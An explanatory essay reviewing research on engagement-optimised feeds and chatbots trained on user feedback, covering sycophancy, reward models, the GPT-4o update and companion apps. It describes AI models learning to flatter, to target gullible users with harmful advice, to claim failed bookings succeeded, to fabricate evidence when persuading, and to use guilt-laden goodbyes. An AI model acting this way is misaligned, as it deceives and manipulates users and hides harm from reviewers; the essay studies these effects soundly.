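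This was not a controlled experiment, and political parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own tone. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Still, a comment is a poor proxy for a meaningful exchange when strangers are arguing about a headline, even if it works well between two sisters. The points also changed what publishers and parties wrote. When employees later proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, Zuckerberg said he wouldn't launch the change if it significantly reduced the interaction score.

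### Feeds ranked for other ends

The obvious alternative to ranking posts is to show them in chronological order. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and reviews the public evidence. In experiments in 2020, largely chronological feeds cut time spent on Facebook by 20 per cent and on Instagram by 10 per cent over three months. They also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70 per cent on Facebook, because the normal ranking included checks on quality as well as predictions of engagement.

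Those quality checks show that engagement over a week can be a poor guide even to engagement over a year. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising. Facebook switched off some quality measures for a random group of users, whose activity rose slightly in the first month but was lower than other users' after two years. Companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A company that ran longer tests would therefore sometimes make better choices for its users, even if it cared only about its own growth.

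Platforms can also ask people whether a post was worth their time, and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms already did this. But the predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Other researchers have ranked feeds for social goals. Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other, on the theory that such posts are less divisive. The largest trial is Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what American volunteers saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The 9,386 people in the analysis had either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives:

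- Two versions promoted posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage.
- Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- A fourth showed political posts that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

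Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That would undo roughly two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Only two of the alternatives had a clear effect individually: the one that demoted outrage as well as promoting better posts, and the one that added news. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy or support for political violence.

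The result fits some earlier trials better than others. Stray and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues demoted hostile political posts on X for ten days and narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points. A 2026 study by Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in hostility between parties. Several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 reduced reshares or posts from like-minded sources and also found no change. Removing posts from a feed may have less effect than changing which posts are at the top. The effects could be larger if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, since the extension couldn't alter phone apps or give politicians a reason to post differently, but no trial has tested that.

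Engagement barely changed. The alternative algorithms cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and raised it by 0.32 on X. So, at least on X, the existing algorithm did not offer the best available trade-off between time spent and social harm. But users reported slightly worse experiences overall, by 0.038 standard deviations, and the drop was largest, at 0.068, among those who received extra news.

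The news feed also reduced polarisation more than any other version. A designer who went by users' reported experience would have dropped it, while one who went by minutes spent would probably have dropped it on Facebook and kept it on X. Choosing it to make politics less hostile means giving people a feed they like a little less, which is a decision about the common good that designers can't settle from users' clicks or survey answers.

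## What AI systems learn when trained on users' reactions

Unlike a feed, which chooses among posts that people have already written, a chatbot writes its own messages. Training it on users' reactions can therefore change the advice it gives as well as its tone. The evidence comes partly from companies' accounts of their own products and partly from experiments in which one language model plays the user of another.

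### From a tap to a training reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which developers give the chatbot a prompt, score its replies, and adjust it to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score can combine signals such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

Users react to few messages, and they never see most of the replies a chatbot writes during training. The developer therefore trains a second system, called a reward model, to predict from past conversations how a user would react to a given reply, and uses that prediction as the training reward. The reward is a proxy for the user's reaction, which is itself a proxy for what the user values.

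Chai, whose app lets people talk to AI characters, used a reward model in 2023 without retraining the chatbot itself. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, explain that the chatbot drafted four replies to each message and the app sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. In live tests this made conversations up to 70 per cent longer. The team also compared three things that the reward model could predict, giving each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days:

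| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will write back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three approaches, predicting whether people would write back lengthened conversations most but retained the fewest users. Retention may have been lowest partly because an annoying reply can also make someone write back. Chai's researchers treated engagement as the goal, so they didn't test whether users who stayed were glad they had.

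Meta later did this on a larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight successive versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long live tests, seven of the eight raised engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent on the company's measure of breadth and 19.4 per cent on its measure of depth. The main training reward came from paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. The team found users' own signals too noisy for this, so it used them only to help select training examples, by predicting whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

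### Why a proxy fails under pressure

A proxy can work well on ordinary replies and fail once training begins to favour whatever scores highest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Developers usually train for a high reward while limiting how far the chatbot moves from its original behaviour. The ideal solution to that problem is

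new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the reward for the reply and β is how strongly training favours reward. The symbol ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a user says something false. Before training, the chatbot agrees 30 per cent of the time and corrects them 70 per cent of the time. Users slightly prefer agreement, so the reward is 0.6 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting.

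| Training pressure (β) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chatbot agrees | 30% | 54% | 76% | 90% |

The users' slight preference is the same in every column, so stronger training alone turns it into near-constant agreement. In practice, rewards vary within each kind of reply, and under strong pressure a few agreeable replies with very high rewards can outweigh a lower average reward. Shapira and colleagues found rewards that favoured agreement on a substantial share of the prompts they tested. The formula also suggests that a chatbot that almost never agreed with falsehoods before this training will still rarely do so afterwards, because multiplying a tiny probability by a modest factor leaves it tiny.

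### Hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of training on real users' reactions. People using Meta's AI assistant could press and hold a message to add a heart, which they did for about 0.1 per cent of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, including 100,000 with hearts, to predict how likely a reply was to receive a heart.

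They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked with retention. When the share of messages to which a new user gave hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but people who already liked it may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

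Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the assistant. In all three, they gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, both scored by reward models trained on annotators' choices. They gave predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
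| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | about 1,280 (+28%) |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. But helpfulness fell by about 4 per cent at the lower heart weight and 16 per cent at the higher one, and safety violations rose slightly in both. The 28 per cent rise in hearts was only 0.028 percentage points, so the link between hearts and retention gives little reason to think that the extra hearts kept many people using the assistant.

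The heart-trained versions learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart as they leave a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. These versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. One answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when the user typed gibberish. This was bad both for users and for a company that wanted them to keep talking.

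The replies also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so a developer who trained the claim-checking assistant on hearts could expect warmer replies, but not more accurate ones.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 the same kind of signal contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

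OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its fuller account in May added that the update had introduced a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much the new reward contributed, so the episode can't show what effect that reward would have had alone.

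OpenAI's release of a sycophantic update shows how a company can miss the problem. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the users' response. If people like flattery, testing whether they like a flattering model will favour releasing it.

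### Gameable users

The users in that test may have differed a great deal from one another. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked what happens when only some users reward bad behaviour. They call a user gameable if a harmful response can lead that user to give good feedback. They repeatedly had a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to simulated users and retrained it on the most positively and negatively rated conversations. The experiments covered four settings:

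| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking travel, with a faulty booking tool | Not hearing about the fault | To say that failed bookings had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
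| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Williams and colleagues first made every simulated user gameable, then reran the therapy setting with fewer gameable users. When only 2 per cent were gameable, the model still learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else suitable advice. It could distinguish the two groups from background notes, which described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. The result also held when the notes didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

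Simple arithmetic explains why such a small group matters. Suppose honest answers score 0.6 with everyone, while flattery scores 0.9 with the gameable 2 per cent and 0.3 with the rest:

- Always flattering averages 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.312.
- Never flattering averages 0.600.
- Flattering only the gameable users averages 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606.

Any test would reveal the harm if a model flattered everyone, but flattering only the 2 per cent of users whose feedback can be gamed is harder to detect. It raises the average by 1 per cent, which looks like a small improvement. The other 98 per cent of users get the same answers as before, so a reviewer who reads 20 random conversations has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

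Targeting raises the average score only if the system can identify gameable users. With these scores, flattering someone who has a probability q of being gameable yields 0.3 + 0.6q on average, which beats 0.6 only when q is above one half. Only one user in 50 is gameable, so a clue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others to raise q past that threshold. A single remark would rarely be a strong enough clue, but a chatbot with a record of months of conversation may have many clues to combine. Paid annotators are harder to target, as Williams and colleagues point out, because the model usually has no information about them.

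Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped. In the booking setting, however, this filtering stopped the false claims of success but led the model to discourage the trip, a subtler tactic that also earned good feedback. For example, the model questioned whether the weather in New York was good enough for a visit.

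When made to write out its reasoning before replying, a trained model almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but it suggests that developers who check a well-meant system by reading its stated reasons could miss harmful behaviour.

### When the system cannot tell users apart

A chatbot that can't recognise which users want flattery may flatter everyone more. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They gave the trained model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. Readers had judged half of the posters to be in the wrong.

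Before training, the model told 34 per cent of the at-fault posters that they were not to blame. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among the training users. Training without any validation-seekers left it unchanged. The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who weren't about as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with posters in both groups.

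Asking the model for honesty barely helped. Its endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked it to say if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't. When the researchers instead told the model during training what each user wanted, it sided with users who wanted validation at least 96 per cent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with others.

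In the arithmetic above, a system that couldn't recognise gameable users would never flatter, because the other 98 per cent dislike it so much. But suppose the others minded flattery only a little and scored it at 0.55 instead of 0.3. Flattering everyone would then score higher than honesty once gameable users exceeded about 14 per cent, since 0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.55 is roughly 0.6, the score for honesty. If most users are polite or indifferent, a minority could therefore cause the system to flatter everyone.

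### Whether larger models do less harm

Williams and colleagues worked mainly with one small model. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models, the largest about 28 times the size of the smallest. Half of the simulated users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

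In the therapy setting, larger models tended to do less harm. The rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every larger model did less harm than every smaller one. In the other two settings, larger models tended to do more harm, with correlations of +0.81 for advice on trying something harmful and +0.72 for political questions.

In the therapy setting, the model was told that it was acting as a therapist and that certain users were vulnerable. In the advice setting, it was a friendly chatbot, and the only clue to users' vulnerability was that some wrote as though they wanted approval. Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to find which differences mattered. Casting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger models and greater harm. The pattern came close to that of the therapy setting only after they also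 described users' vulnerability openly and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seemed better at heeding an explicit warning, but also at detecting and exploiting an unspoken wish for approval.

Safety training, rather than model size, seems to have protected users in the therapy setting. Two medium-sized models without safety training did as much harm there as the smallest chat models. This fits the formula for training pressure, because safety training makes harmful replies rare and this kind of training can only reinforce replies that the model produces. But the protection can fail as training continues. One model showed no harmful targeting for the first half of its training, then its harmful targeting rose sharply and exceeded that of the two smallest models in its family. The largest model in the experiment was far smaller than today's leading systems, so neither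 trend can safely be extended to them.

### The limits of simulated users

Every user in these experiments was a language model following a script, and the researchers decided what the gameable users would reward. The 2 per cent figure is therefore an assumption, and nobody has measured the real share of such users. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that an assistant became markedly less honest even when only 10 per cent of its users were biased, but those users were simulated too.

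Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated feedback doesn't represent users in general, and call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that the feedback only needs to resemble that of a small minority of users, and that repeating the experiment on real people, some of them with drug problems, could be unethical. Eshuijs and colleagues checked their measure of harm against three human raters, who largely agreed with it. They could check the simulated satisfaction scores only against a second language model, and the agreement was low.

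The experiments establish that ordinary training methods can find and exploit gameable users if such users exist and the system can recognise them. The records from Meta and OpenAI establish that real users' reactions can push a chatbot towards cheerfulness and flattery, but contain no evidence that it singled anyone out. (What engagement-seeking chatbots do to real people is a separate question, with its own trials.)

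### Whether a good goal prevents the problem

In the examples so far, models were rewarded for pleasing users. A well-meant system might have a better aim, such as persuading people to look after their health. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested how training a model to persuade changes its methods. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One model acted as the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade another, acting as a juror, to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when it made something up. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's training reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

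Training made the models more persuasive. The smaller of the two main models moved a sceptical juror from 10 per cent to 59 per cent on average before training, and to 96 per cent afterwards. Its fabricated claims also rose from about one per trial to more than six. Across both models, the number of different unacceptable tactics per trial, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressing the juror to change their mind, rose by more than a quarter.

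The trained models then played a nutritionist encouraging a patient to improve their energy levels, a goal few people would object to. They again made up substantially more claims than before training, and the larger model made up more than twice as many. They had learned to do this in the courtroom task, so the result doesn't show what training on nutrition advice would have done. But there is little reason to expect better from such training. The courtroom reward depended on how far the juror's belief moved, regardless of whether the defendant was guilty. A reward for moving a patient towards a better diet would likewise not depend on how the model did it.

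Logical argument, an honest tactic, was associated with larger changes in belief, as were fabrication and misrepresentation. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest, so training could strengthen whichever tactic the model found first. Some fabrications may have been mistakes, because the models became worse at recognising their own false claims during training.

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the model which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Teaching it to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them but barely changed its use of unacceptable tactics. Subtracting points for each such tactic worked best. This cut their number by more than half, but made the models much less persuasive than without the penalty. Showing the models honest examples from a stronger model first reduced the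 tactics further and made the models more persuasive than the penalty alone did.

The claim-checking assistant has the same weakness, because its training reward is 1 whenever the user checks the next claim. As long as it can only choose between praise, a badge and nothing, it can pick a bad moment but can't invent anything. If the developer lets a language model write the messages, the model might correctly tell a user that two of her last five posts were false. It might also tell her that a post has misled thousands of people, when nobody has counted. If the invented claim leads to more checks, training will favour it, even though the app is meant to spread accurate beliefs.

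The targeting arithmetic applies here as well. Suppose a user has a 60 per cent chance of checking another claim after a plain message. An alarming message raises that chance to 90 per cent for the 2 per cent of users who are easily frightened and lowers it to 30 per cent for everyone else. If an assistant with a million users can recognise the easily frightened ones, it will send the alarming message only to those 20,000 people, and the developer will see the overall checking rate rise from 60 to 60.6 per cent.

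A penalty for made-up claims would help if the developer accepts fewer checks in return. The booking experiment suggests that the assistant might replace those claims with, for example, true but carefully chosen stories about people ruined by a false post. If the developer scored users on accuracy instead of counting checks, the assistant would gain nothing by misleading them about the claims themselves. It could still exaggerate how many people a false post had reached, because that number doesn't affect the score.

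## What engagement-seeking chatbots do to their users

Experiments with simulated users can show what a chatbot learns to say, but not how its messages affect people. Many people now turn to AI for company. In a survey of 2,028 British adults reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, including 8 per cent who did so every week and 4 per cent every day. Most of them used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and far fewer used companion chatbots, which are offered as friends, partners or confidants. Companion chatbots are more popular with the young. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had tried one.

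### Goodbyes that keep people talking

The clearest evidence of cause concerns how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then announced that it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps. On five of them, an average of 37 per cent of replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to delay the exit, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness companion that operates as a public benefit corporation, used none.

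De Freitas and colleagues then ran four experiments with about 3,300 American adults. In one, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
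| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The paper describes the largest rise in messages as up to 14-fold, though the most effective reply kept people for only another 82 seconds. That is little time for one person on one evening, but an app can use such replies at the end of every conversation.

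Curiosity explained why people stayed when the chatbot promised one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every manipulative condition. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. These explanations are weaker than the main result, because the researchers randomised only the replies, and participants reported their feelings afterwards. But the conversations also suggest that people were not staying for enjoyment. Among 250 people who wrote again after a manipulative reply, 75 per cent repeated that they wanted to leave, and a company that counted messages would have recorded even those as engagement. Some 43 per cent were polite about it, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

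The tactics also carry a commercial risk. In the last experiment, they made people more willing to abandon the app, criticise it to others and hold the company legally liable, especially when the language was needy or coercive. Promising one more thing is neither needy nor coercive, so a company could keep the most effective tactic and drop the ones that users resent most. None of the participants had a long relationship with the chatbot, and guilt in particular might have more effect on someone who has confided in a companion for a year.

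### A month with a warmer chatbot

Kirk and colleagues tested a more general quality, how strongly a chatbot's behaviour invites a relationship. In an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, they identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. Adding this pattern while the model ran made it warmer, and subtracting it made it colder. A number, λ, set how much they added or subtracted, from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest. Each of the 2,028 adults in the survey talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

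The trial uses the distinction between wanting and liking from addiction research. Participants rated how engaging and likeable each conversation was, as a measure of liking, and reported each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, as a measure of wanting. On average, the two diverged. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the colder versions more. Sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week with every version, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. People who had used a warmer version also ended the month about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship.

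Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their wanting rose while their liking fell. That figure means little by itself, since a quarter of people would show this combination by chance if the two trends were unrelated and each was equally likely to rise or fall. The comparison between groups is more informative. One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, and for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics instead of politics.

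Sadness at parting is also an imperfect measure of wanting. Much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad that something is ending without depending on it. People can also want something, in Robinson and Berridge's sense, without being aware of it, as the cocaine users did, and a questionnaire would not detect that.

Using a warmer chatbot for four weeks neither helped nor harmed people's mental health on average. The estimated effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of ±0.05. The warmer versions improved people's mood during conversations, but this effect shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended up very slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The politics group seemed to have improved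 compared with people in a separate study who had used the chatbot only once, so the emotional conversations may have failed to provide a benefit rather than caused harm.

The other large month-long trial is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The expressive voice clearly increased engagement, raising average use from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2.

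The trial's best-known result is less clear. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these differences. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of that. Everyone also used a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness during the month could have come from the season or the holidays.

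At equal levels of use, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and dependence than text, though the advantage faded among heavy users. This comparison is flawed because the voices made people talk for longer, and holding use constant leaves out any effects of that extra time. The two trials' results also differ on personal conversations. Fang and colleagues found that these were associated with less dependence than freely chosen topics, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations made people rely on the chatbot considerably more than political ones did. The different comparison topics or measures of dependence may explain this.

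### Flattery and the people it leaves out

Sycophancy might affect users' relationships as well as their opinions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. The models sided with the user in 51 per cent of disputes in which readers of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

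In a live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also rated its replies 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again, so a developer who relied on users' ratings would have chosen the sycophantic version. The effects on judgement were larger in an experiment with 804 people and invented disputes. The researchers measured intentions after one conversation and did not check whether participants later apologised.

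Flattery usually comes with warmth, which makes it hard to tell which one affects users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in five experiments, in which every chatbot had the same instructions on tone and differed only in how it treated the user's views. In the longest experiment, 1,364 American adults were assigned to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks.

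People with the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent just as much time with others, but the people in their lives compared less favourably with the AI. People with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but with the sycophantic chatbot this gap was only 0.13 points. When another 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 55 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging chatbot praised its objectivity.

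The effects are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. Three weeks may also be too short for dissatisfaction to change whom people spend time with.

### Beliefs that feed on agreement

Flattery could do more damage if its effects accumulate. Suppose a user thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her colleagues are plotting against her. She assumes that a chatbot would agree 80 per cent of the time if she were right and 40 per cent of the time if she were wrong. Each agreement then doubles the odds she gives to the plot, so three conversations raise her belief from 60 per cent to 75, 86 and then 92. If the chatbot agrees with everyone, its agreement is not evidence of a plot, and her belief should have stayed at 60 per cent. One disagreement from someone she trusted equally would have lowered it from 60 per cent to 33.

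The chatbot's replies can change too, because a language model writes each one in response to the conversation so far. As the user's messages become more certain and detailed, an agreeable chatbot has more to agree with and elaborate on. The user's certainty and the chatbot's agreement then reinforce each other, a process known as belief amplification. In the previous section, simulated users who rewarded agreement on politics taught a model to endorse even extreme views. That simulation shows how users can affect a chatbot, but neither it nor the arithmetic above shows how real people weigh a chatbot's agreement, and many of them surely discount it.

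The evidence from people is mixed. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with invented disputes, the chatbot that didn't flatter told people they were in the wrong, so part of the difference between the groups may come from this correction rather than from the flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study included a neutral chatbot for comparison. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those whose chatbot challenged them, but no more certain than those with the neutral one, and their certainty did not grow over the three weeks. That counts against a spiral in ordinary users with ordinary problems. However, the researchers erased the chatbot's memory after each session, which removed part of the loop, and they did not recruit people prone to delusions. The study did not test a commercial chatbot that remembers months of a user's suspicions, which would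 be harder to do ethically.

### Loneliness, relieved and prolonged

The best evidence of benefit concerns loneliness. In earlier work, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Moen (2026), writing for an app maker in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, reports that in short experiments a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Someone who is miserable late at night may have nobody to call, so the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often no conversation at all.

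The relief people feel after talking to a chatbot may not last. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with nearly 300 students in their first term at university. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted daily with a chatbot designed to be as supportive as possible, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal. This doesn't contradict the short experiments, because they measured how people felt straight afterwards. It suggests that the students were lonely because they lacked human company, and a stranger could become a friend.

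Loneliness and the use of companion chatbots may each encourage the other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Lonelier people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and those who did tended to become lonelier later. Following people over time helps establish which came first, but it can't rule out that something else caused both, such as an illness that keeps someone at home.

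An experiment can rule that out by taking the chatbot away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension to block 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. The two-week group also saw more people face to face. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again. Their mood and general well-being did not change.

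About 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3 per cent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Zhao and colleagues infer that an assistant can displace human contact just by answering questions that people used to ask each other.

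That inference needs some caution. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes anyone who depends on it heavily. In the one-day group, 26 per cent dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, so the people who remained in each group may have differed. Those who gave up AI also knew they had, which might have prompted them to ring a friend or report feeling better.

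### People who choose companions

Surveys and interviews reach people who chose to use chatbots, whereas trials assign chatbots to people who might never have chosen them. However, surveys and interviews cannot show what users would have been like without chatbots. A survey of 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters and user-made personas, appeared in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. An earlier version, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), reported that only 12 per cent of users named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51 per cent described their relationship with one in words such as "friend" or "partner".

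Users who sought companionship reported lower well-being than other users. The difference was larger among those who used chatbots intensively and those who confided in them most, though the result for confiding appeared only when the researchers classified users by their stated reasons for using chatbots. Confiding in a friend usually goes with feeling better, and the opposite pattern here may partly reflect that people in distress have more to confide. Of the most revealing conversations that users shared with the researchers, 18 per cent touched on suicidal thoughts, and those users would probably have reported low well-being whatever the chatbot did.

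In the same survey, heavier chatbot use in general, as distinct from use for companionship, was associated with higher well-being. People with fewer friends were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but it did not seem to make up for having fewer friends.

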